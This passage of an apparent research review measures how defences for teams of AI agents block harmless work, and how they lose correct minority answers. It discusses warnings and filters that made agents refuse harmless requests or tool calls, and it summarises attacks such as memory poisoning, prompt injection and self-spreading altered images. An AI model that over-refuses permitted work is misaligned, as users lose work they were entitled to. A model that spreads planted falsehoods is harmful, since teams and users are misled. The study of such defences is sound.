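In one of BlindGuard's published failures, a team had to work out the probability that a pupil called Marcus would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged some honest agents as outliers because they set out their calculation in an unusual format or added an assumption of their own, such as a 50% chance that a substitute teacher would collect the homework. Malicious agents could escape detection by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. This is a concern for anyone who wants a team to keep a range of viewpoints.

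In another case, all of a team's messages passed through one central agent, which BlindGuard wrongly flagged and cut off. The mistake happened to stop a real attack that had reached the central agent from spreading further. This false positive would count as a good result under a measure of attack success. In a run without an attack, the same mistake would have left the remaining agents unable to reach each other.

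In BlindGuard's main experiments, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scored higher than a randomly chosen honest agent ranged from 60% to 94%, depending on the task and on who could write to whom. The detector always flagged the three highest-scoring agents, because every attacked team contained exactly three attackers, so it cut off one honest agent for every attacker it missed. The same rule would cut off three honest agents in a run with no attackers. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging agents above a fixed score, which makes it possible to flag nobody, and found that this performed comparably to the first rule under attack.

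### False-positive rates on real traffic

Bhowmik notes that most security evaluations of agents measure how well defences stop attacks but rarely report how the defences affect ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim similarly complain that tests of prompt-injection filters seldom measure false positives. *Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that the widely used InjecAgent benchmark reports how often attacks succeed but doesn't measure the agent's usefulness. Without that measure, a defence can look secure simply because the agent has stopped doing useful work, as *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes. Practice may be improving, since *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists the false-positive rate among the standard measures and notes a shift towards reporting usefulness alongside security.

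Developers have records of what real users ask for, which academic researchers usually lack, and Anthropic has published several rates based on them.

In 2025, Anthropic tested the first version of its constitutional classifiers, filters that stop users from extracting dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons. It compared refusals with and without the filters on traffic from free and Pro users of its Claude.ai service. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. Since nearly all such traffic is presumably harmless, the increase approximates the false-positive rate reasonably well.

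Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, says that this refusal rate made the first version less practical to deploy. Both statements can be true, because a difference too small to establish in 5,000 conversations would still mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million. In the new version, a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. Anthropic reports a much lower refusal rate for this version.

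The check in Claude Code's auto mode also works in stages. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the whole system had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, while the first stage alone had a rate of 8.5%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The later stage therefore reduced false alarms from roughly 850 to 40, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, describes an outside test that used 128 invented scenarios around four jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The agent took 253 actions, of which 111 were harmless. Auto mode blocked 22 of the harmless actions, or 19.8%, which is about fifty times Anthropic's figure. In jobs that involve deleting or stopping things, harmless actions closely resemble dangerous ones, whereas ordinary work includes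 many routine commands. The testers also classified actions by a different standard, a language model's judgement with human checks, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about which actions the user had authorised.

Anthropic has since made the check stricter. In August 2026, it announced that the check missed 7% of test attacks, down from 12%, after the company worked with Apollo Research to find weaknesses. The announcement doesn't include a new false-positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the stricter version blocks more harmless actions.

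Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included at least one blocked action. It presents this as evidence that the check is effective without slowing down legitimate tasks. But the figure counts all blocks, justified or not. If false alarms occurred independently at the old rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a block. Somebody would have to review a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were justified.

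### The value of a blocked message

Even a perfectly measured false-positive rate doesn't show how much the blocked messages mattered. Suppose the bridge team exchanges 100 harmless messages, and only one of them, the correction notice, affects whether the team gets the right answer. One filter flags a single message at random in each run, so it blocks the notice in 1% of runs. Another flags only the notice, every time, because it contains the word "Disregard". Both have a false-positive rate of 1%, but the second filter causes a wrong answer in every run.

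More generally, let fᵢ be the chance that the filter flags message i, and let vᵢ be the fall in the team's expected result if that message is missing. If the losses simply add up, the expected loss per run is

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

A test on harmless messages estimates the average of the f values. It doesn't measure the v values or show whether the messages most likely to be flagged are also the most valuable. They may be, because filters can rely on trigger words such as "ignore" and "disregard", which people often use when they correct an important error.

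The loss also depends on whether the information can get through another way. Shire and Kim note that a user can sometimes rephrase a request after a model refuses it, whereas a text blocked by a filter in front of the model never reaches it. Claude Code allows retries, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

Final scores can't replace a count of flags, however. When Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard on questions without any attack, the team's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the undefended team's. The detector may have left the honest agents connected, or the team may have answered about as well without those it cut off. Experimenters have to record flags and final answers in the same runs to tell which happened. Bhowmik also found that accuracy alone doesn't show how often a defence withholds memories from an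 agent.

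## Experiments on whole systems and the task performance they lose

Experiments on complete teams of agents can relate what a safeguard blocks or changes to what the team still achieves. Researchers usually run these experiments to test their own defences.

### Warnings and implanted memories

Peigné and colleagues used their simulated laboratory to compare four defences, none of which blocks messages or removes agents. Two are the passive and active warnings in each agent's prompt. The other two, which they call vaccines, are false memories. Before a run starts, the researchers add a record to each agent's history in which it received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent only refused, while in the active one it also messaged the other agents to stop the request from spreading. None of the remembered requests involved explosives; one was to send the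 laboratory's microscope to a given address.

The seven agents started each run with an instruction to improve the crystal structure of a material. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious prompt to one of them, chosen at random from all but the lab manager and the agent that ran the robot. They used twelve prompts three times each, which makes 36 runs for every combination of model and defence, or 180 runs per defence across five models.

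In a separate test, the researchers measured how the defences affected agents' compliance with harmless requests. They took 30 agents from ordinary runs, each with seven messages of history, and gave each one six unusual but harmless requests. They repeated this for each model with each defence and with none, and another language model judged whether the agent had complied. They count 5,400 trials across six models but list results for only five.

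| Defence | Attacked runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With 180 runs per row, chance could easily explain why the active vaccine scored slightly better on explosions than the warnings, but not a 35-point fall in accepted requests. The active vaccine gave about as much security as either warning without measurably reducing accepted requests, so the refusals were not necessary for security.

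The averages hide large differences between models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defence, 26.1% with the passive warning and 16.7% with the active one. Both warnings raised that model's share of safe runs, those without an explosion, from 80.6% to 100%, but the passive vaccine did the same and left acceptance at 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, the warnings reduced the share of safe runs from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7%, and the model also refused more harmless requests. The passive vaccine did not help the small GPT-4o mini, whose laboratory exploded in half of the runs with or without it.

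One column of the table counts attacked runs and the other counts harmless requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. Suppose an attacker targets one run in a thousand, and every run contains one unusual harmless request. Over a thousand runs, the passive warning would prevent about 0.1 explosions on average and cause about 350 refusals, or more than 3,000 for each explosion prevented. A laboratory might accept even that ratio, but it would have little reason to while the active vaccine is available.

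All of these models belong to OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 generations. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting requests is only a proxy for collaboration, and they suggest measuring the results of the whole system instead. In the laboratory runs, they scored explosions, not progress on the material. The proxy could overstate or understate the loss in performance, because one refusal may prevent a team from reaching the right answer while another has almost no effect. The researchers also added the defences to agents already at work, and assumed that agents defended from the start would behave the same way.

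### The same detector with isolation and with correction

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compared isolation with correction directly. Their defence, AcMAS, works on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it produces text. It first averages the activations of agents in attack-free runs. During a task, it measures how far each agent's activations point away from this average, on a scale where 0 means the same direction, and flags the agent if the distance δ exceeds 0.12. It then shifts the activations towards the average and has the agent answer again:

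new activations = old activations + λ × (average − old activations)

λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), capped at 1. An agent at a distance of δ = 0.13 moves about 4% of the way to the average, while one at 0.35 or beyond moves all the way, so a false alarm near the threshold should do little harm. An isolation rule treats borderline and extreme agents the same way. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it works only for models that run on the developer's own machines.

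Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS against BlindGuard and G-Safeguard, two detectors that isolate the agents they flag. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks. The tests used synchronous teams, whose agents work in fixed rounds as the bridge team does, and asynchronous teams, whose agents each start when their input is ready. The table gives the share of honest agents that each detector flagged, averaged here over five kinds of test.

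| Detector | Synchronous team | Asynchronous team |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 33% | 55% |

Two general methods for finding outliers in networks did even worse, with rates between 46% and 70%. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard learn from who writes to whom in each round, which helps explain why they do worse without rounds. G-Safeguard's rate also varied widely. In synchronous teams its standard deviation was above 30 points, more than its average, so it must have flagged few honest agents in some runs and most of them in others. An isolation rule that used such a detector would usually do little or no damage but would occasionally remove most of the honest agents.

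These comparisons change both the detector and the response. Xu and colleagues also ran a version of AcMAS that keeps the detector but isolates flagged agents instead of correcting them. Five agents answered questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires facts from more than one document. They divided the work of identifying the names in the question, retrieving documents, selecting evidence, reasoning from it and writing the answer. The attack planted false information in agents' memories. The team completed 98% of its tasks with correction and 68% with isolation.

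False alarms account for very little of that thirty-point fall, since 96% of the agents the detector flagged were compromised. The fall comes mainly from isolating compromised agents whose roles nobody else on the team could fill.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. One agent identifies Tolkien, another retrieves his biography, and a third works out the country. The attacker has planted a note in the second agent's memory that Tolkien was born in England. If the defence removes that agent, the false birthplace disappears, but the third agent has no birthplace to work from. If the defence corrects the agent instead, the agent reports Bloemfontein, and the team answers South Africa.

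The example also suggests a limit to correction. The formula doesn't supply missing facts, so the agent has to find the right birthplace in its documents or in what its model learned in training. Tolkien's birthplace is easy to find in both, but the bridge team's 7-tonne limit appears only in the correction notice. If an attacker had overwritten that notice in the finder's memory, shifting the finder's activations could make it reason more normally but probably couldn't recover the figure.

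The completion rate counts every task for which the team produces a final answer, right or wrong, so a team that repeats the attacker's lie has still completed its task. The attack success rate was 5% with correction and 15% with isolation, possibly because a smaller team has fewer honest agents to contradict an attacker the detector missed. Isolation was therefore worse on both measures, so the experiment doesn't show a trade of useful work for security.

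Isolation led to a completion rate of 68% and an attack success rate of 15% with both AcMAS's detector and G-Safeguard, even though G-Safeguard flagged honest agents about five times as often on the same questions. Perhaps the detector's accuracy hardly matters once the team has lost any one of its roles. Somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on such a close match, especially as the only people to have run it were testing their own method. The AcMAS paper also gives two completion rates for the full defence on these questions, 98% and 96%, which is some indication of the noise.

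### Accuracy, and how much of the gap is collateral damage

Accuracy is more informative than completion, and Xu and colleagues report it for three question sets. CSQA tests common sense, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HotPotQA is scored by the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

| Condition | CSQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
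| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard (isolation) | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Attack, BlindGuard (isolation) | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| Attack, AcMAS (correction) | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

Both isolating defences are much better than none. Assuming an ideal defence would roughly restore the clean score, G-Safeguard fell 20 points short on CSQA and almost 27 points short on HotPotQA. Some of this shortfall comes from successful attacks, at rates of 19% on CSQA and 15% on HotPotQA. If these rates describe the same runs as the accuracy figures, successful attacks could explain nearly the whole gap on CSQA but at most 15 points on HotPotQA, so the other 12 or so must have a different cause. The most likely cause is the lost role, since about a third of the runs with G-Safeguard ended without any answer.

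AcMAS came within 1.5 points of the clean score on all three sets. This is an impressive result for correction, but it is partly due to the better detector. The comparison includes no attack-free run with a defence switched on, so it does not measure C, the loss in clean runs.

The detector's low false-positive rate depends on calibration for each task. When Xu and colleagues used average activations from CSQA on a test with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 attack-free examples from the new task to the 100 old ones did not lower this rate. It fell to 16% with 200 new examples and to 7% with 300. In such cases, they recommend replacing the old average with a new one, which takes 50 to 100 examples to calculate.

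If a developer moved a defended team to a new task without recalibrating, an isolation rule would isolate every agent. Correction would keep every agent but pull them all towards the average from the old task. Even with good calibration, pulling agents towards an average could weaken an honest agent's unusual view. The same worry applies when a social media platform rewrites posts instead of deleting them.

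### Teams that can spare an agent

Isolating agents should reduce task performance less when every agent can attempt the whole question. As a rough check, Shi and colleagues' results compare SAIGuard, which acts on messages, with six defences that isolate agents. Each team had eight agents and faced three attack instances. Averaged over four kinds of attack, accuracy was 63.8% without a defence, 80.1% with XG-Guard, the best of the isolating defences, and 89.8% with SAIGuard.

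SAIGuard's lead of almost ten points is weaker evidence for leaving agents in place than its size suggests, because SAIGuard also stopped more attacks. Most of its lead comes from the two kinds of attack where that difference was large.

| Attack | Accuracy, XG-Guard | Accuracy, SAIGuard | Successful attacks, XG-Guard | Successful attacks, SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool outputs | 68.2% | 88.2% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
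| Poisoned memories | 78.4% | 94.3% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Prompt injection | 87.0% | 88.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Altered messages | 87.0% | 89.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Where the two defences stopped about the same share of attacks, their accuracy differed by only one or two points. The last row is especially useful because the attacker there changes messages between honest agents, so a defence that removes the senders removes honest agents. BlindGuard did slightly better than XG-Guard against these attacks and came within one point of SAIGuard. If it cut off three agents per run, as in its developers' own experiments, the team lost three honest members out of eight but hardly any accuracy.

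The test questions explain much of this. The prompt-injection test used school mathematics, and the altered-message test used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A single agent can answer either kind, so losing a voter changes little, as the voting model with shared errors predicts. Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026), in *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, likewise found that accuracy in clean runs stayed at about 78% when better calibration cut wrongful permanent isolation from 2.29% to 0.54%. However, such rare isolations could hardly have affected accuracy.

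The contrast with HotPotQA matters when choosing a benchmark, because a rule that removes agents may appear to have little effect on a team of interchangeable voters but can stop a team of specialists altogether.

### Harmless items deleted along with threats

A few experimenters count the harmless material that a defence destroys. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, did this for agents that chat in pairs about images. Each agent keeps an album, normally of ten images, and passes one on whenever it asks the questions in a conversation. The attacker plants an image with small alterations that make agents choose it repeatedly, so it spreads from album to album and triggers harmful replies.

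Their defence has each agent rehearse future conversations with itself in several invented personalities. A healthy agent should pick different images and say different things in each role. If the images and the replies are both too similar, the defence treats the agent as infected. If the agent's behaviour has just changed abruptly, the defence deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, repeats the rehearsal with each half, and keeps splitting the suspect parts until each contains three images or fewer, then deletes those images.

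In a test with 1,000 agents, 40% had two infected images, 40% had one and 20% had none. The defence removed 97.7% of the infected images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. With albums of ten images, it removed about 1,700 harmless images along with about 1,170 infected ones.

The deletion rule can cause nearly all of this loss even when the defence makes no diagnostic mistakes. Two rounds of splitting divide an album of ten images into groups of two or three, so deleting an infected image's group also deletes one or two other images. If the infected images sit at random positions and the defence classifies every group correctly, the rule alone would preserve 80.4% of the harmless images, almost exactly the reported share. A better detector would therefore save very few additional harmless images. Splitting the groups further would save more, but it would require additional rehearsals.

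Ma and colleagues compared this with two cruder rules. Emptying the album of every agent diagnosed as infected removed about as many threats but far more harmless images. Deleting the newer half of the album removed only about half of the threats, roughly what deleting half of the images at random would achieve, so a comparison with this rule shows how much the search for infected images adds.

The diagnosis wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of healthy agents, depending on the attack, and 12% to 15% of all flagged agents were healthy. Ma and colleagues write that 70% of the agents in this test were infected, but their published rates are consistent with 30%. If only 1% were infected, almost nine out of ten flagged agents would be healthy.

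They also measured how varied the recalled images remained over 64 rounds, compared with a system that had neither an attack nor a defence. With three of the four models, the agents kept at least 96% of that variety. With the fourth, InternVL2, they kept 54%, although no agent became infected in those runs. The cause is unclear. Having fewer images to choose from could reduce variety, but it should have affected the other models as well. Without the defence, the same attack left only 14% of the variety.

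### Defences with no measurable cost

The best evidence that a defence can work with almost no loss of task performance comes from a test of single agents rather than teams. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) studied software agents that fix reported bugs in real programs. Their filter acts on tool calls, such as commands to run a script or change a file, rather than on messages between agents. They ran each defence on 85 tasks without an attack and on 340 attacks, so readers can compare the harmless calls it blocked with the work the agents finished.

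| Defence | Harmless tool calls blocked, no attack | Tasks solved, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | none | 75.3% | 84.1% |
| Drift | 1.0% | 67.1% | 83.5% |
| AgentSentinel | 2.5% | 76.5% | 33.8% |
| AgentBouncer | 3.4% | 72.9% | 10.6% |
| AgentSpec | 25.9% | 63.5% | 28.8% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 71.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

AgentBouncer, the researchers' own defence, stopped nearly the same share of attacks as LlamaGuard-Tool. The agent solved about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as it did unprotected, but almost none with LlamaGuard-Tool. LlamaGuard-Tool blocked most commands that write files or run scripts, and the agent never submitted a solution in three quarters of the tasks.

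AgentBouncer normally applies fixed rules to routine operations and uses a language model to judge the rest. Joos and Pradel also tested a version without the language model, which refused everything the rules didn't cover. No attack succeeded against it, the best result of any defence in the study, but the share of solved tasks fell from 72.9% to 8.2%.

The full version of AgentBouncer blocked something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, more than AgentSentinel or Drift, but it made only 0.25% of them fail. It blocks individual requests that a running program makes to the operating system, and the program can often continue after a request is refused. For instance, a command that lists files looks up each file owner's name in a system file. When AgentBouncer denies access to that file, the command prints the owner's number instead. In the attack runs, these lookups made up 79% of the false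 positives. AgentSentinel stops the whole process, so each of its false alarms makes a tool call fail, although the agent usually recovers by trying again.

AgentSpec lowered task performance more because one of its fixed rules blocks every use of Python, which these agents need to test their changes. They could still write solutions but had to submit most of their code untested, and the share of solved tasks fell by eight percentage points. The same rule also stopped many of the attacks, so a looser rule would have let more of them through.

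Three of the defences in the table scored higher than the unprotected agent, probably by chance. With 85 tasks, a simple comparison of two success rates has a margin of error of more than ten points either way. AgentSpec's loss could also be due to chance, though the ban on Python is a good reason to think it is real. "No measurable cost" is therefore compatible with a real loss of several points. Ruling out a loss of more than two points with the same simple comparison would take nearly 4,000 tasks for each version of the system. Comparing the versions task by task reduces that number, but probably not to 85.

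## Correct answers held by a minority of agents

Running more tasks will not reveal a loss that leaves the final score unchanged. For example, losing the bridge team's finder does not affect the score if the other four agents would have outvoted it anyway. Researchers have counted how often a lone agent is right and how often its answer survives a debate, and these counts give some idea of how large this loss can be.

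### Disagreement as a warning sign

An honest agent that disagrees with its team is at particular risk of being flagged because many defences treat disagreement as a sign of attack. BlindGuard flagged honest agents for unusual reasoning, and other defences compare the agents' answers.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose giving the same subtask to several agents and keeping the response that is closest in meaning to a large enough share of the others. They expect honest responses to resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones, as long as most agents are honest. But in the bridge team, the four agents that rely on the old report would give similar answers, so the rule would pick one of those.

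*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an isolation rule that starts from the team's final answer. Agents whose answers match it score +1, and all others score −1. The rule then works backwards through the rounds. A separate language model marks each message +1 if the receiver went along with it, −1 if the receiver contradicted it and 0 if it made little difference. To score an agent in a given round, the rule multiplies the mark on each message the agent sent by the receiver's score in the following round, then averages the results over all the receivers. It then averages each agent's scores over all rounds and removes the messages of any agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5.

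Suppose the finder answers "no", the other four answer "yes", and no agent changes its answer. The finder then scores −1 in every round and the others score +1. The rule compares these scores with each other and doesn't use the true weight limit. The finder differs from each colleague by 2, so the rule removes its messages. Each of the others differs from its colleagues by only 0.5 on average. If the team split three to two, both agents in the minority would average exactly 1.5, which is still enough for the rule to remove their messages.

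In tests where attackers argued for wrong answers, the rule raised a five-agent team's accuracy from 76.3% to 85.4%, close to the 88.4% it reached without an attack. Dissenters in such tests are usually attackers, whereas all dissenters are honest when there is no attack.

Some designs give a lone agent a better chance of prevailing. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer partly by its agreement with the others and partly by a small language model's check of its content. It also avoids counting copies of the same model as independent support. An agent with low scores has less influence on the current answer and on later ones, so an agent that is often right alone could lose influence over time. In clean runs, this method reached 66.75% on mathematics problems, against 59.25% for an equal vote, but scored 1.75 points below an equal vote on programming tasks. So using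 agreement as evidence doesn't always lower accuracy, though these runs involved no debate.

### How often the lone agent is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of agents that disagreed with the majority and were right. The debates were between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, three models from different companies. Each had a role, such as a rigorous auditor who resists conformity. The agents first answered alone and then debated for two rounds, in which they saw each other's responses and had to say whether they had changed their position and why. The 1,754 questions came from six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense, common misconceptions and what pronouns refer to.

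After the debate, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions. The lone agent was right on 175 of these, or about one in four. A majority vote answered 74.3% of all 1,754 questions correctly. A perfect rule for deciding when to side with the lone agent would have added those 175 questions, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points to 84.3%.

He et al. tried to recover some of these answers with a classifier called Minority Sentinel. It uses 22 features of each debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the reasoning without being given the right answer. A model made of many small decision trees uses the features to estimate the probability that the lone agent is right. If the probability is high enough, the system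 replaces the group's decision with the lone agent's answer.

A correct flip replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one. A wrong flip replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. Net gain is the difference between the two as a share of all questions, including those without a split:

net gain = (correct flips − wrong flips) / all questions

Minority Sentinel made 39 correct flips and 9 wrong ones, so its net gain was 30 / 1,754, or 1.71 percentage points.

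| Decision rule | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Always follow the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| Perfect rule | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

The judge in the table is GPT-4o, which reads the whole debate and chooses a side. It rescued more right answers than Minority Sentinel but made the system worse overall, because more than half of its flips were wrong. According to He and colleagues, this is due to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. A newer model might judge better.

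The figure of 1.71 points is probably a little high, because He et al. chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions that they then scored. A single threshold for all six benchmarks gave 1.08 points. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting.

The table may also overcount wrong flips for the rules that flip often, because it treats the majority as right in all 511 splits where the lone agent was wrong. If the majority had been right in all of them, the system would have been right on about 74% of the remaining questions, no better than on the split ones. That is unlikely, since answers are usually more accurate when agents agree. Both sides were probably wrong in some of the splits. Flipping those answers would not lower accuracy, so the judge's real loss may be smaller than 1.37 points.

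### Why accuracy misses the loss

Suppose an isolation rule removes the lone dissenter after the debate but before the vote. On each of the 686 split questions, the vote changes from 2–1 to 2–0. The same answer still wins, so accuracy stays at 74.3% and, by this measure, the rule causes no collateral damage.

But the rule has deleted all 175 right answers that the majority rejected. No better decision rule can recover them, so the highest possible accuracy has fallen from 84.3% to 74.3%. Removing agents from the losing side never changes the winner of a majority vote, whatever the number of agents. The 10 points are the most that a better decision rule could have gained, and the best method tried so far recovered less than a fifth of them. Still, a developer who tested the isolation rule first and added something like Minority Sentinel later would find no split votes left for it to work on.

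If the experimenter looks only at accuracy, a random-removal baseline makes the problem worse. Removing one of three agents at random would usually take away a member of the majority and leave a tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the lone agent's answer wins in a third of the splits. By the counts in the table, this would add about 58 right answers and lose about 170, lowering accuracy by 6.4 points. The rule that removes every dissenter would therefore look much better than random removal, even though it deletes every right answer held by a minority.

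Disagreement is also a useful warning, even when nobody knows which side is right. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven language models judged whether programs were correct. Before any debate, two thirds of the panel's errors came on split votes, so a developer could have caught many of them by sending split decisions to a person or a test. A filter that removes dissenters would make these decisions look unanimous.

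An agent removed before the debate also loses its chance to persuade the others. This can lower accuracy, and the size of the drop depends on how often agents change their minds for good reasons.

### What debate does to a correct minority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied such changes of mind with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, some players always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. Agents must work out each player's role from what the players say about each other. The researchers built 1,800 puzzles with four to nine players and used 100 for each version of the experiment.

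In the standard version, three agents of different strengths first worked on the puzzle alone. They then discussed one player at a time, and each could revise its answer after hearing the others. A majority vote settled each player's role. Debate raised the share of puzzles that the team solved completely from 17% to 69% with four players, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

The improvement depended on who held the right answer at the start of a round. Agents in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% on GPT-5 mini. Those running on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Wu, Li and Li also found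 that agents held on to a correct minority position more readily than they gave up a wrong one.

These rates give a rough estimate of how often a dissenter with the correct answer would win a vote. In a team of three, a dissenter that keeps its answer wins if at least one of the other two agents adopts it. If each does so independently with probability 34.4%, the dissenter wins 57% of the time. If the probability is 3.6%, it wins 7% of the time. The same isolation rule could therefore do serious damage in a strong team and very little in a weak one, where the dissenter would probably have lost anyway. The calculation is only illustrative, because some of the corrections counted in these rates may have happened without a correct dissenter in the discussion.

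Shu found that one round of debate can remove most dissent. The seven models first judged 600 programs without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, they saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. Among the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after the first round of debate, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

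Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model had the right verdict on 16 of those. After three rounds, the panel was still wrong on 22 of the 24, each time unanimously. The right verdict therefore survived in at most 2 of the 16 cases, even though no filter was in use. The real loss may be greater, since the excluded programs were more contested.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity after a debate. When Shu asked the models to reconsider their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did after a debate. To count correct minorities, researchers therefore have to record them in the first round, before the agents see each other's answers or reconsider their own.

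Other debates end with much more disagreement. In a study by He and colleagues, agents still disagreed on 39% of questions after two rounds, perhaps because they had been given contrasting roles. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, yet at most 3.26% of the honest agents that had started with the right answer gave it up. Those agents could still be outvoted, but their answers remained available to anyone who looked for them. An experimenter therefore can't use another system's figure for how often correct minority answers normally survive.

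### Suppressed minorities in medical teams

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for lost minority answers in systems that imitate a consultation between medical specialists. Their audit covered six such systems and six sets of medical questions, half of them with images, for a total of 14,400 cases. They first defined ten kinds of failure by examining logs of earlier runs. An automated auditor then followed each case and recorded failures at set points without intervening.

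The auditor counted a correct minority as suppressed if an agent in the minority gave the right answer but the system kept the majority's wrong one. This happened in 5.11% of cases. In one of them, an agent in the role of radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the system followed two other agents that judged the ventricles normal.

The suppression rate was about 3.8% when the system first combined the agents' views, and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Cases that reach a second round are probably harder and more disputed to begin with, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that further discussion makes suppression more likely. But the extra rounds clearly didn't solve the problem. In 98% of all cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence.

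Three medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, 40 for each kind of failure. They rejected 48 of its 200 positive findings and found 6 failures among the 200 cases it had passed. If those averages hold for suppressed minorities, about a quarter of the cases counted in the 5.11% are false alarms, but the auditor also missed failures in 3% of the far more numerous cases it passed, which could offset them. The figure is best read as roughly one case in twenty.

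The 5.11% figure is also a share of all cases, not just those in which a minority was right. If a minority had been right in 6% of cases, the systems would have suppressed nearly all of those correct answers, but if it had been right in 30%, most would have prevailed. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that the problem is common enough to matter in medicine, but not how often a correct minority prevails.

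### What it costs to protect dissenters

In the debates that He and colleagues studied, lone dissenting agents were wrong almost three times as often as they were right, and a wrong agent can also persuade the other agents.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* with teams of three honest agents, some of which read a false passage supporting a wrong answer. They compared each debate with a plain vote among three agents that answered independently, with the same number having read the passage. They used three models and questions on common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement.

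With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the plain vote. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent persuaded agents who would otherwise have outvoted it. Filtering out that agent's messages before the debate might have prevented much of this loss.

Misinformed agents did more damage because they disagreed more often and because some of them spoke last. An agent that disagreed with a misinformed agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in no more than 17% when it spoke first. A developer could therefore limit the damage by changing the speaking order, without silencing any agent.

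True information also seems to spread somewhat better than false information. On the common-sense questions, a single correctly informed agent gave the team 48% to 81% of the gain from three such agents, while a single misinformed agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss from three. The difference was smaller on general knowledge questions, where one model showed none. These figures also suggest how much a team can lose if a filter cuts off the only correctly informed agent before a debate.

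In some of Becker and colleagues' tests with one misinformed agent, a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. When the information was true, the warning did not measurably reduce accuracy, although the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3. Peigné and colleagues had much worse results with their warnings, which made agents refuse many harmless requests. The difference may be because Becker and colleagues warned agents about a source, not about other agents' messages.

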